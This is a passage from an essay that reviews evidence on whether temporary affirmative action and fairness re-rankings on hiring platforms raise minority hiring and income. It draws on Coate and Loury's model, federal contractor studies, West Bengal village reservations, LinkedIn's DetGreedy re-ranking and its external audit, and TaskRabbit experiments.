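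Biased employers could spoil this test by passing over good B candidates wherever they appear. The platform can check for this by hiding names from some evaluators, as Avery and her co-authors did. To find out whether noisy scores are the problem, it could give a random sample of B candidates a more reliable assessment, such as a work test. If the ranking had been discounting their scores only because those scores were noisy, the strong candidates should move up and the weak ones down, with little change in the group's average.

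The result of the swap test also holds only for the part of the list where the platform ran it. A rule that requires 10% of the top results to come from group B may bring in only candidates who are nearly as good as those they replace. Raising the requirement to 30% would bring in candidates from further down the list, so the platform would have to test again before assuming that the loss in quality was still small.

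## Do gains last after the policy ends?

Defenders of a temporary correction expect it to cause a permanent change, so that even after it ends, employers keep choosing the kind of candidates it moved up. This could happen in three ways. Workers might learn more because they expect a fair chance, employers might get better at judging applicants they used to pass over, or employers might find out that they had been wrong about a group. Economists have developed the theory of the first in most detail, but the best evidence of lasting gains points to the other two.

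### How a hiring target can end a stereotype or preserve it

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled two groups of workers with the same abilities. Each worker first decides whether to learn a skill, which is harder for some people than others. Employers can't see who has learned it, so they use each worker's group and an imperfect test result to decide who gets a better job that every worker wants but only skilled workers can do.

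In their main example, a worker can pass the test, fail it or get an unclear result. A pass proves that the worker has the skill, and a fail proves that the worker lacks it. Suppose 30% of skilled workers and 20% of unskilled workers get an unclear result. An employer who thinks well of a group hires its members even when their results are unclear, while an employer who thinks badly of it hires only those who pass.

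Workers respond to how they expect employers to treat them. Learning the skill raises a worker's chance of getting the better job by 80 percentage points (from 20% to 100%) if employers accept unclear results, but by only 70 points (from 0% to 70%) if they insist on a pass. Fewer members of the distrusted group therefore learn the skill, which confirms employers' low opinion of the group. No single employer can fix this, because workers decide whether to learn before they know who will assess them.

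Now suppose the government requires employers to fill the better job at the same rate from both groups. If the minority is small, the cheapest way to comply is to leave the majority's standard alone and lower the minority's. Employers start accepting unclear results from minority workers, which makes learning more worthwhile. But fewer minority workers have the skill, so accepting unclear results doesn't quite equalise the rates, and employers also have to hire some minority workers who failed. That makes learning less worthwhile, because a worker without the skill may get the job anyway.

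Either effect can outweigh the other. The table gives two versions of the example in which the minority is 5% of workers and the cost of learning is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Target ends the stereotype | Target preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better job to a worker | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Employer's gain from a skilled hire, relative to the loss from an unskilled one | 1 | 2/3 |
| Skilled share at which employers accept unclear results | 40% | 50% |
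| Skilled share of the majority | 44% | 56% |
| Skilled share of the minority before the target | 38.5% | 49% |
| Skilled share of the minority under the target | 44% | 44% |
| Skilled share of the minority after the target ends | 44% | 49% |

In the first version, the minority's skilled share rises to 40% in the first generation of workers and then gradually to 44%, the same as the majority's. Employers then have no reason to treat the groups differently, so ending the target changes nothing. In the second version, the share falls instead and settles at 44%, when employers hire about a fifth of the minority workers who fail the test. Once the target ends, employers again require workers to pass, and the old gap returns.

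The difference comes from how many workers fail. In the second version most of the majority has the skill, so relatively few minority workers fail either, and to close a given gap employers have to hire a larger share of those who do fail. A one-point gap in skill then grows to about 1.3 points in the next generation, whereas in the first version it shrinks to about 0.8 points.

Coate and Loury proved that the bad outcome doesn't depend on the details of this example. By their rough rule, a target will work when the test is a poor guide to who has the skill, or when learning the skill would cost the average worker more than it's worth, even under the standard that most encourages learning. The first version of the example meets the second condition, since learning is worth at most 0.44 to a worker and costs 0.5 on average.

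While the target is in force, employers in both versions place workers from the two groups in the better job at the same rate. A regulator who looked only at hiring figures would see complete success in either version and couldn't tell whether it was safe to end the target.

Coate and Loury thought that paying minority workers a bonus for getting the better job would usually be more reliable than a target. The bonus makes learning the skill more worthwhile, and a large one that the government phases out gradually can end the stereotype. Paying employers to promote minority workers can backfire as a target can, by leading them to lower their standards. The workers' bonus doesn't help a group that employers never put in the better job, because its members won't learn the skill for a bonus they have no chance of getting. A target may be the only way to start for that group.

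Laboratory experiments support the target more than they support the hope that its effects will last. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tried to reproduce both of Coate and Loury's outcomes in the lab. They easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but their subjects' behaviour diverged from the bad one. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, first led participants playing firms to discriminate against one group of workers, then paid them to hire from that group. Discrimination almost disappeared, whatever the size and length of the subsidy. When the payments stopped, it returned to its original level, although the longest subsidies had somewhat more durable effects. The firms' beliefs about the workers had been slow to change, which helps explain the relapse. These simple interactions probably gave firms little scope to get better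 at assessing workers, which real employers can do.

### American contractors

The best record of temporary affirmative action in private firms comes from Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson issued in 1965. It required firms with at least 50 employees and a federal contract of $50,000 or more to compare their workforce with the qualified people available locally, set goals and timetables for correcting any shortfall, and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. Because firms win and lose contracts, thousands were subject to the order for a while and then no longer were.

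In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Conrad Miller (2017) used this turnover for two event studies covering 1978 to 2004. They tracked the Black share of a workplace's employees before and after it first came under the rule, and before and after it permanently stopped being covered. Miller compared the 36,030 workplaces in his main sample with others that never held a contract.

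Before their first contract, the Black share at these workplaces was not rising relative to the comparison group. Over the next five years it rose by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of roughly 14%. In the five years after the rule stopped applying to a workplace, the share rose by about another 0.8 points. Growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year just before the rule stopped applying to 0.17 afterwards, but the slower pace is close to what Miller found when workplaces first came under the rule. For scale, he calculates that an increase of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans in those years.

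These workplaces grew before winning their first contract and shrank around the time they lost their last, but the Black share of their employees kept rising. To check whether the share rose merely because other employees left faster, Miller looked at workplaces that grew after losing their contracts and found a similar pattern.

An obvious objection is that these firms expected to win another contract and kept complying in advance. Miller rejects this for several reasons:

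- The rule didn't apply to firms without a contract, and a firm's racial make-up wasn't supposed to affect its chances of winning one. Workplaces about to get their first contract had almost the same Black share as those that never got one, so employers don't seem to have believed otherwise.
- The chance of holding a contract the following year fell from about 55% for current contractors to about 25% after one year without a contract and 8% after four. By then former contractors were no more likely to win one than firms that had never had one, yet their Black share was still rising.
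- Some firms may have kept their new hiring practices because dropping and restarting them would be expensive. In that case, firms with good reason to expect another contract should have kept them up more. But the Black share rose just as fast at firms that never won another contract as at firms that later did.

The third test assumes that firms had some idea whether they would win again, which seems reasonable but is hard to check.

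Miller's own explanation is that the rule led employers to invest in better screening. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same ability, averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and an employer hires anyone whose predicted ability is above 60. If its assessments have a reliability of 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, it hires about 15% of the first group but only about 8% of the second, because the formula for statistical discrimination pulls less reliable predictions further towards the average. An employer that rarely hires from the second group has little reason to pay for a better assessment. A rule that makes it hire more of them gives it a reason, since each mistake now costs more. The employer might train personnel staff, design a job test or build links with schools and employment agencies, all of which remain useful after the rule stops applying.

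The direct evidence for this account is suggestive. Miller cites research by Harry Holzer and David Neumark, who found that contractors used more screening methods than similar firms. He also found that the Black share of employees tends to rise as a workplace grows, and larger employers, for reasons unrelated to diversity, screen more thoroughly. But larger employers differ in many other ways. He can't rule out that Black employees recommended people they knew, that applicants preferred workplaces with more Black staff, or that managers changed their minds about Black workers.

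He is more confident that Coate and Loury's mechanism isn't responsible. Workers usually look for jobs across a local market, so a rule covering one employer should hardly affect whether they learn a skill.

### Why studies of the same order disagree

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) studied more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003 using the same government reports. Kurtulus also found that gains survived after firms stopped being contractors, but in her results most of the increase came within four years of the first contract. Black and Native American workers benefited most, and Hispanic and Asian workers didn't gain. Progress was fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s and then slowed substantially.

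Miller calculates that Kurtulus's published estimates imply an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points in the Black share, far below his own figure. He attributes much of the difference to the comparison group. Kurtulus compared firms holding contracts with firms that didn't hold one at the time, some of which were former contractors. If the rule permanently raises the Black share by 0.8 points, and half the comparison firms were once contractors, the comparison will show an effect of only 0.4 points. This method understates the effect more when the gains last longer.

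More recent evidence is less encouraging. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, found that the order had no effect on the Black share of employees at firms that came under it between 2001 and 2014. It also didn't raise earnings or help other protected groups. A Census Bureau version of the paper (2022) adds that firms just above the $50,000 threshold did no better than those just below it, and that randomly assigned audits had no effect. The three economists suspect that enforcement was weak, and think that firms met the formal requirements without changing how they hired.

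Weak enforcement can't be the full explanation, though. Kurtulus describes how officials under President Ronald Reagan rarely punished contractors in the 1980s, but Miller found gains in a period that includes those years. By 2001, most large firms may already have had personnel departments and formal tests, so a rule that worked by improving screening would have had little left to improve. That would fit Miller's account, but nobody has shown it.

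President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If Miller is right, the Black share at former contractors should hold steady or keep rising. The share should barely change if the later study is right, because the order had already stopped having any effect. A stable share would therefore fit both studies, and only continued growth relative to firms that had never held a contract would support Miller's finding over the later one. That growth will be difficult to isolate because the revocation released every contractor at once, so researchers can't use the differences in timing that his method relied on.

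### Police forces after the court orders ended

American police forces faced much stronger pressure than contractors. In a well-known case, judges ordered Alabama's state police to hire or promote one Black officer for every white one until the upper ranks were at least 25% Black. Many such plans later expired or lost in court, and Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied what happened next. (This is Amalia Miller, not Conrad.)

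Miller and Segal's 2008 draft covers 479 of the largest state and local police forces. Courts imposed affirmative action plans on 117 of them, and 67 of those plans ended between 1973 and 2005. The plans raised Black employment by about 4.5 percentage points in the lower ranks and 6.2 in the higher ranks, beyond the national trend. Women gained little. Miller and Segal found no loss of the gains in the 15 years after a plan ended, compared with forces that had never been sued. But Black employment in forces whose plans ended quickly fell behind that in forces whose plans continued, although it had grown at the same rate in both groups until then. It made little difference whether a judge had struck the plan down or it had expired, which is some reassurance that the plans didn't end because of how these forces were doing.

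Slow turnover could explain part of this. At the 4% a year that Justin McCrary estimated for Chicago, about 46% of a force's officers leave in 15 years. If hiring had returned at once to the old pattern, the forces should have lost up to nearly half of the gain in that time. The loss would have been smaller than that because officers hired under a plan were probably younger than average, and so less likely to leave, but some of it should still have been visible. So the forces seem to have kept hiring more Black officers than they would have without the plans, but fewer than they would have under continued pressure.

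A new entrance exam is a kind of screening investment, and a police force that replaced its unproven exam to satisfy a court would probably have kept the new one. Miller and Segal also mention that senior Black officers may help junior ones succeed, so promotions made under a plan could have kept helping new recruits after the plan ended.

### Village councils in West Bengal

The randomly reserved village headships in India give the clearest evidence on beliefs. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) surveyed about 13,000 people in 495 villages in one district of West Bengal, where these reservations began in 1998. By 2008 some councils had reserved the post twice, some once and some never.

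Men in councils where the leader's post was reserved for a woman for the first time rated their leader about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men in councils that had never reserved it. Where the post had been reserved twice, men rated the second woman as highly as men in never-reserved councils rated their leaders, nearly all of whom were men. The ratings women gave showed no clear difference in either case.

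The second woman might have been a better leader than the first. To check, the researchers had villagers judge an imaginary leader from a recorded speech or a short description, with the same words for everyone but a male leader for half of them and a female leader for the other half. Men in villages that had never had a reserved post judged the male leader more effective, but this gap disappeared in villages that had had one.

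Living under a woman leader changed men's beliefs about women and leadership, but not their preference for male leaders. In a rapid word-sorting test, these men associated women with leadership more readily. A similar test of whether they liked male or female leaders showed no change, and people in reserved villages were just as likely as people elsewhere to say they preferred a man. If anything, men in reserved villages stated that preference more strongly.

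Voters still elected more women after the reservations ended. Women won 10.7% of council seats open to both sexes where the post of council head had been reserved for women for the previous ten years, against 4.9% where it had never been reserved. Across six districts, women won 18.5% of open elections for council head after ten years of reservation, against 11% where there had been none. A single five-year term had no clear effect on either share. These estimates are imprecise, partly because only 20 councils in the main district had the post reserved twice. Changed beliefs may not be the only cause, since women leaders could have inspired others to stand, and parties could have got used to looking for female candidates. Only part of the rise came from women heads winning re-election.

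Longer policies had more lasting effects in several of these studies. Elections in West Bengal changed only after two terms, the longest subsidies had the most durable effects in the laboratory, and Conrad Miller found that growth after deregulation was stronger at workplaces that had been contractors for longer. If corrections to rankings work in a similar way, a trial of a few weeks will probably provide little evidence about whether their effects can last.

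### What a re-ranking could change

None of these studies involved a ranking, so applying them to platforms is inference. The main difference is that the contractor rule and the court orders put pressure on employers, whereas employers can ignore a platform's re-ranked results.

A worker will learn a skill in response to a re-ranking only if she knows about the re-ranking, expects it to last and depends on that platform for much of her work. A correction by one job site among many is about as unlikely to change workers' decisions as a rule covering one contractor. A correction by a dominant platform might have more effect, and Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, worked out how a temporary rule could then produce permanent equality.

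In the model, workers decide how much to invest in education and then apply for a first job. A rule requires firms to fill these entry jobs from both groups in proportion to each group's size. Workers who are hired build up a record of good or bad work, and firms later choose freely among them for permanent jobs. Each worker's record also affects their group's reputation. A better reputation makes it easier for the group's next generation to invest, perhaps because more of their neighbours have good jobs. Eventually both groups do equally well, the entry rule no longer changes anyone's decisions, and the government can drop it.

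Hu and Chen's rule probably avoids Coate and Loury's trap because it covers only the first step, so workers still have to perform well to get the permanent job. A re-ranking is similar in that moving a woman up a list doesn't guarantee her a job. But their rule guarantees her group a share of the entry jobs, where workers build the records that start the process. Extra exposure without a job adds nothing to her record. Their model also assumes that the groups have equal natural ability and that a good reputation benefits the next generation. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, point out that remedies of this kind are very slow because a new generation has to notice the opportunity and invest before it enters the job market.

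Better screening could come sooner, but the platform would have to do it. An employer who can skip the women on a list has no new reason to develop a better test for them, but a platform that has to place more women near the top without annoying its customers has a reason to find out which women are good. It might offer work tests or learn to read unfamiliar qualifications, and it would still have that information after the rule ended. A platform that just added points to every woman's score would not gain this information.

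Coate and Loury thought the simplest cure for a stereotype would be to make employers treat workers with equal test results equally, but they ruled it out because a regulator can't see what employers see. A platform can see the scores and profiles behind its own list, so it can enforce equal treatment there, though not in the interview.

Beliefs will be harder for a platform to change. The West Bengal villagers lived under a woman leader for five years at a time and saw what she did. An employer scrolling past a woman's profile learns almost nothing about how women perform, and a small employer who hires once a year learns very slowly even if he hires women. Public reviews could speed this up, because everyone can read about one customer's experience. But reviews mostly describe one worker, and it isn't clear how far they would change anyone's opinion of other women.

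### When employers undo the correction

A platform may also change what its own recommendation means. Suppose it gives a badge to candidates who pass a test, and 80% of good candidates and 20% of weak ones pass. Groups A and B each have 100 candidates, with 50 good candidates in A and 30 in B.

| Who gets a badge | Badges | Good candidates among them |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, by passing the test | 50 | 80% |
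| Group B, by passing the test | 38 | 63% |
| Group B, with 12 extra badges to match group A | 50 | about 50% |

An employer who knows how the badges work will trust group B's badges less, even when everyone has to pass the same test. Giving group B extra badges reduces that trust further. The employer can then demand more of group B's candidates at interview, which offsets some of the advantage the platform gave them.

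Kannan and colleagues studied this problem using a college instead of a platform. The college admits students based on an exam, can set a different cut-off for each group, and then grades the students it admits. Employers know the admission rule and each student's group, and hire anyone whose expected ability is worth the cost. If the grades carry any information and employers differ in how good a worker they need, no sensible admission rule will make them all ignore group membership. Nor can the college give equally able students from the two groups the same chance of being hired, unless it admits nobody.

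The college can achieve both aims by withholding grades and setting one very high admission standard for everyone. A platform could copy this by showing employers a short list of excellent candidates with no scores. But employers would still interview them, and the interview acts as a grade. The badge example could also be solved perversely, by making the test harder for group B until its badge-holders are as good as group A's. Krishnamurthy and Edlin, in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, similarly found that when a stereotype comes from social inequality, a college may not end it by treating all applicants alike, and ending it can require a higher standard for the disadvantaged group.

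These results apply only where the groups differ in the ability being measured and the test is unbiased. Kannan and colleagues say employers would respond very differently to biased exams, because anyone who passed despite the bias is probably better than their score suggests. If the platform's ranking has been placing women too low, correcting it would make a high position mean the same for women as for men, and a well-informed employer would have no reason to undo the correction. Employers who don't understand the ranking could still discount the women, at least until they had hired some.

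### What the ranking itself remembers

Re-ranking could also have a lasting effect without changing any worker or employer, because many rankings are trained on their own past results. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple model of this, the Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early luck has permanent effects.

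Suppose a platform has recorded 70 clicks on men and 30 on women, and each new click goes to a group with probability proportional to its past clicks. Without intervention, women's expected share of new clicks will stay at 30%. If the platform splits the next 100 clicks evenly and then stops intervening, women will have 80 of the 200 recorded clicks, and their expected share will stay at 40%. Because new clicks depend only on past clicks and not on quality, the correction lasts even though nobody has learned anything, and a mistaken correction would last just as well.

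Feedback can also make a correction backfire. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) modelled lenders whose decisions in one round affect who applies in the next. As Kannan and colleagues summarise it, fairness rules could leave the disadvantaged group better or worse off, depending on how the loans changed later applicants. Gohar and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider research that making each decision look fair can fail to produce fairness over time, and may even increase discrimination.

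If a platform adjusts clicks for position, past rankings affect later ones much less than in the urn model, because the platform's estimates depend on what users do now and not on where candidates used to rank. If some employers still never click on a woman when the correction ends, as in the ten-person list from the first section, women will lose their extra exposure as soon as the platform goes back to sorting by relevance. The West Bengal study suggests that seeing women succeed might change the minds of employers who doubted women's ability, but perhaps not of those who just don't like hiring them.

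## Does a higher position lead to more hires and income?

A quota gives a person a place, whereas a re-ranking gives them only more attention. An employer then has to look at the profile, get in touch and make a hire. The worker has to do the job and get paid, and on many platforms the customer leaves a rating that affects the worker's next position. The gain from a higher position can shrink at any of these steps.

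For a single search, a candidate's expected pay is roughly a product:

expected pay = chance of a look × chance of contact after a look × chance of a hire after contact × pay for the job

In the ten-person list from the first section, moving the women from 8th, 9th and 10th to 2nd, 5th and 8th raises their exposure, which measures only the first factor, by 47%. If the other three factors stay the same, their pay also rises by 47%. But if employers who look at the women in their new positions contact them a third less often than before, the gain disappears, because 1.47 × 0.67 is slightly less than 1. The later factors can also rise, for example if employers take a high position as a sign of quality.

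### What a top position is worth

The best measurement of the whole chain comes from a five-week experiment in 2021 on a large online market for remote work such as programming, design and writing. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Workers could bid for one of three slots at the top of an employer's list of applications, and the platform randomly assigned 106,788 employers to different versions of that list. One group saw the paid applications at the top with a "Highly Interested" label, another saw them at the top with no label, and a third saw the ordinary list, as if nobody had paid. Workers didn't know which version an employer would see.

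This design separates three effects that are easy to confuse.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference in the chance of a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and unpaid applications in the ordinary list | Who chooses to pay | +101% |
| Paid applications at the top without a label, and in the ordinary list | Position | +32.5% |
| Paid applications at the top with and without a label | The label | +8.3% |

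Position and label together raised the chance of a hire by 40.8%, and position accounts for about 80% of that increase. The first row shows how a platform's records can mislead without an experiment. Applicants who paid were twice as likely to get the job as those who didn't, even when paying had changed nothing on the employer's screen, because they were stronger workers, suited the job better or had put more effort into applying.

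The 41% also overstates the gain for people at the top, because it measures their gain relative to unpaid applications, which became less likely to lead to a hire. In the simplest version of the estimates, the chance of a hire rose from 3.0% to 3.9% for a paid application, a gain of about 30%, and fell from 1.5% to 1.3% for an unpaid one. Employers made no more hires in total, so they were mostly choosing different people, though the estimate of total hires is too imprecise to rule out a loss as small as the 0.9% on another platform when it boosted paying workers.

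Filippas and colleagues also found that the gain arose at the interview stage. Paid applications shown at the top with a label were 28.7% more likely to lead to an interview. Once employers had interviewed someone, the boost made no difference to whether they hired that person.

That may not hold for a correction by group, because these applicants chose which jobs to pay for. A worker who suspects she is wrong for a job has little reason to pay for a better chance at an interview that will reveal it. A re-ranking moves people up whether or not they want to move, so some of the extra interviews may go to candidates who don't want the job or can't do it. But if the old ranking had underrated the group, its members might do better at interview than the people they displaced. Paying also moved applicants further than most re-rankings would, straight to the top three of a list that averaged 22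 applications.

In relative terms, newcomers gained about as much from a top position as experienced workers did. They gained less in absolute terms because employers rarely hired them to begin with. The top position therefore helped newcomers but didn't remove the disadvantage of having no record on the platform.

The evidence on pay is weaker. Hired workers who had paid for a boost earned about as much from the job as other hired workers and received similar ratings. Where employers saw no label, boosted workers earned roughly 20% less per job than expected from the ordinary list, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These comparisons cover only people whom employers hired, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

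### LinkedIn's re-ranking

LinkedIn made the best-known correction by group on a working platform. Three of its engineers described it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). A recruiter enters search criteria, and LinkedIn's model scores the people who meet them. The re-ranking program, called DetGreedy, then builds a new list from the top down:

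1. It takes each gender's share of everyone who meets the criteria as that gender's target.
2. At position *k*, it multiplies each target by *k*. The result rounded down is the minimum number of that gender who should have appeared by then, and the result rounded up is the maximum.
3. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the program fills the position with that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
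4. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose the program starts from the list in which the three women rank 8th, 9th and 10th. The target for women is 30%, so the program must place at least one woman by position 4, two by position 7 and three by position 10. The men have higher scores, so they fill the other positions, and the women finish 4th, 7th and 10th. This order is representative by LinkedIn's definition, although, as the first section showed, it gives women only 23% of the exposure.

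LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, saw re-ranked results.

| Measure | Old ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | Baseline | Within 1% |
| Messages that candidates accepted | Baseline | Within 1% |

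Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the top results to its target share, so zero means an exact match. If the results use natural logarithms, as the engineers' definition does, the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target to 99%. If they use base 10, as the engineers' worked example does, the change was from 55% to 97.5%. The company then gave the re-ranked lists to all its recruiters worldwide.

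Geyik and colleagues did not report hires or how many of the messages went to women. The totals may have stayed steady because recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men, which would mean the correction worked. But recruiters may also have scrolled past the women to reach the same men as before, so that the correction changed only the list. The company had the data to check, since it knew whom each recruiter had written to.

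### What auditors found on LinkedIn

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the first independent audit of this system. The researchers ran 78 searches from New York on a cheap version of the recruiter product, without telling LinkedIn, and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and these inferences matched their own reading of the profiles 95% of the time.

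In searches written for particular jobs, women almost always had less than their share of the first 25 places, though the gap mostly closed by the third or fourth page. Across 72 searches, the average skew of the worse-off gender was −0.360 in the top 25 and −0.213 in the top 100, or roughly 70% and 81% of the expected share. LinkedIn had reported 99%. The auditors also compared white candidates with everyone else and found some under-representation at the top, but the pattern was less consistent, and their labels for race agreed with human judgement only 72% of the time.

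The measure always reflects whichever gender is doing worse, so even a random order would score below zero. In a large pool that is 30% women, a random order would average about −0.22 in the top 25 and −0.09 in the top 100. The audit's averages are clearly worse, but chance could explain a good part of the −0.360. The audit is stronger evidence that these searches lacked the near-exact balance LinkedIn had described in 2019 than that they had a large bias against women.

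Behzad and colleagues could not establish the cause. They considered or ran into several difficulties:

- **Hidden candidates.** The cheap product conceals people more than three connections away from the searcher, and the auditors left them out. If LinkedIn had balanced the full list, the visible part could still be unbalanced. This can't be the whole explanation, because women also fell short in searches with almost nobody hidden.
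- **Small numbers.** The top three places can be a third women or two-thirds women, but never 42%. The shortfall remained after the auditors subtracted the part that no ranking could avoid.
- **Page breaks.** The skew jumped at positions 25, 50 and 75, where one page of results ends and the next begins. LinkedIn may be adjusting each page for some other purpose.
- **Unknown scores.** LinkedIn scores people both on whether they suit the job and on whether they are likely to reply. An outsider sees neither score, nor whether the company has changed the system since 2019.

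The cleanest test would have used fake profiles that differed only in gender, much like a correspondence audit, but LinkedIn's spam filters and identity checks blocked them. The auditors thought LinkedIn was probably still applying some correction, since the gaps closed further down the list. That is weak evidence, because a group's share of the people listed so far has to approach its share of the whole pool near the end of the list, and many of these pools had fewer than 200 people.

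The auditors also repeated searches over five days. Women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or the top 50 after the first day. We can't tell from the rankings alone whether LinkedIn was reshuffling women more often, which would make them less consistently visible, or recruiters were hiring them.

### When employers undo the correction

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether LinkedIn's program, DetGreedy, changes whom people choose. The researchers collected three lists of ten real workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom. The researchers recruited 1,079 people from a crowd-work site to play employers, and asked each to pick four workers in order of preference for a moving job,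 an event-staffing job and a shopping job. Some saw TaskRabbit's order, some saw a random order, and some saw DetGreedy's order, which put the women 2nd, 4th and 6th.

The program raised women's share of first choices from 10% to 28% for moving, from 16% to 29% for event staffing and from 21% to 28% for shopping. A random order achieved at least half of each rise, so much of the women's disadvantage had come from where TaskRabbit ranked them. Women's share of all four choices changed less, and the change depended heavily on the workers' profiles.

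| Profiles in the list | Moving | Event staffing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the men had done far more jobs | 16.5% → 18.4% | 18.4% → 22.9% | 19.7% → 25.8% |
| Women's profiles were at least as good | 41.4% → 45.5% | 49.2% → 46.9% | 46.7% → 48.7% |
| Profiles were similar, with almost no past jobs | 11.9% → 21.6% | 22.1% → 27.5% | 19.0% → 24.1% |

A correction can help most in a case like the last row, where employers had little except the order to separate the candidates, and changing it changed whom they chose. In the middle row, employers were already choosing women at a rate well above their 30% share of the list, and moving the women up added little.

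The first row shows that employers resisted the reranking, and a further test suggests why. Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders on the same profiles, so that three men with fewer past jobs competed with seven women. For the moving job, DetGreedy raised these men's share of choices from 15% to 23%, but it had raised the share for women with identical profiles and positions by less than two points. For event staffing, women gained more than twice as much as men. A higher position seems to have persuaded people more when the candidate fitted their idea of who does the job.

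Averaged over all three lists, women's share of choices rose most for moving jobs, by about five percentage points, but it started lowest and stayed lowest. These results support a narrower version of the researchers' conclusion that employers' lasting preferences dampen the effect of fair ranking in jobs like moving.

Some participants had their own policy on gender. In a sample of the longer written explanations, about one in eight people said they had tried to choose equal numbers of men and women, and 35% said they wanted to treat similar people alike whatever their gender. A few favoured one gender in one job and deliberately made up for it in another. A platform can't assume that correcting its ranking will change such people's choices to the same extent, because someone who has already decided to pick two women will pick two wherever they appear in the list.

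This was a simulation, and the participants earned about 85 cents. They saw all ten candidates on one screen, so the experiment was a better test of whether a high position persuades people than of whether it gets a candidate noticed. They had also heard that the computer had more information about the candidates than they did, which probably made its ranking more persuasive.

### Why people follow some recommendations and resist others

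Another experiment seems to point the opposite way. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated AI recommendations that favoured one racial group. People who worked without AI, or with unbiased AI, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. Those who saw biased recommendations chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Wilson's team gave people candidates of similar quality, so people could see no disadvantage in following the machine. The TaskRabbit list with similar profiles was comparable, and there women's share of choices for the moving job nearly doubled. In the list where most men had far more experience, people had a visible reason to disagree with the order, and many did. An explicit recommendation is also a stronger signal than second place in a list. And 90% is the top of a range,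 so we can infer little from it about the typical case.

If this explanation is right, both corrections and mistakes in a ranking will have the most influence where candidates are hard to tell apart. Deference to the ranking lets a good re-ranking help underrated women, but it would also let a biased one shut them out. People seem to defer less when they do the searching themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. It found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the results fairer still.

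### Equal shortlists, unequal hires

A gain can also disappear without any bias. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) showed in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women need not lead to equal numbers of hires, even if the hiring manager treats both alike. The result depends on how similarly the algorithm and the manager judge candidates.

Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for one job, and quality is spread the same way in both groups. The algorithm shortlists the five best men and the five best women. If the manager cares about exactly what the algorithm measured, she hires the best of the hundred applicants, who is a woman 20% of the time. That person would make the shortlist with or without the equal split, so the split changes who gets an interview but not who gets the job. If the manager instead judges by qualities unrelated to the algorithm's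 score, all ten people on the shortlist have the same chance, and she hires a woman half the time.

Most real cases fall between these two. Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms and found that equal shortlists did little to diversify hires when the algorithm ranked candidates much as the manager would. They suggest designing the algorithm to rank candidates differently from the manager. In their simulations, this substantially raised the share of women hired without much loss in quality.

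The purpose of the correction determines whether the first outcome is a failure. When the manager hires a woman 20% of the time, each woman who applied has the same 1% chance as each man. When she hires a woman half the time, each woman's chance is four times each man's. Someone who wants individuals treated equally would prefer the first outcome, and someone who wants to integrate the firm would prefer the second. A report that gave only the make-up of the shortlist would mislead them both.

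This finding is also relevant to re-ranking by platforms that train their models on past hires. The better such a model predicts what employers want, the less a place on the first page should affect whom they hire. This is an inference, because the study examined shortlists of applicants, not search rankings.

### The same exposure can bring different income

Even two people who convert attention into work equally well may not earn the same from it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose that platforms share out income instead of exposure. They treat a provider's income as a sum over all the occasions on which the provider appears:

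income = sum of (exposure × income per unit of exposure at that moment)

Suppose two equally good restaurants each get 100 units of exposure a week. A unit brings in £2 at lunchtime and 50p in mid-afternoon. The first restaurant gets 80 units at lunchtime and 20 in mid-afternoon, so it earns £170. The second gets 20 at lunchtime and 80 in mid-afternoon, so it earns £80. A platform that tracks only exposure would count this as fair. Under the team's proposed rule, income over time should be proportional to relevance, so the platform would have to give the second restaurant more lunchtime exposure.

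One research team built a ranking method that tracks each provider's income and moves up those who have fallen behind. It distributed income more fairly than the methods they compared it with, and the quality of its results stayed competitive. But the team simulated the incomes, using patterns from the records of 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 products in an online shop, and didn't measure what any ranked person earned. The method also needs someone to specify how much income each unit of exposure will bring.

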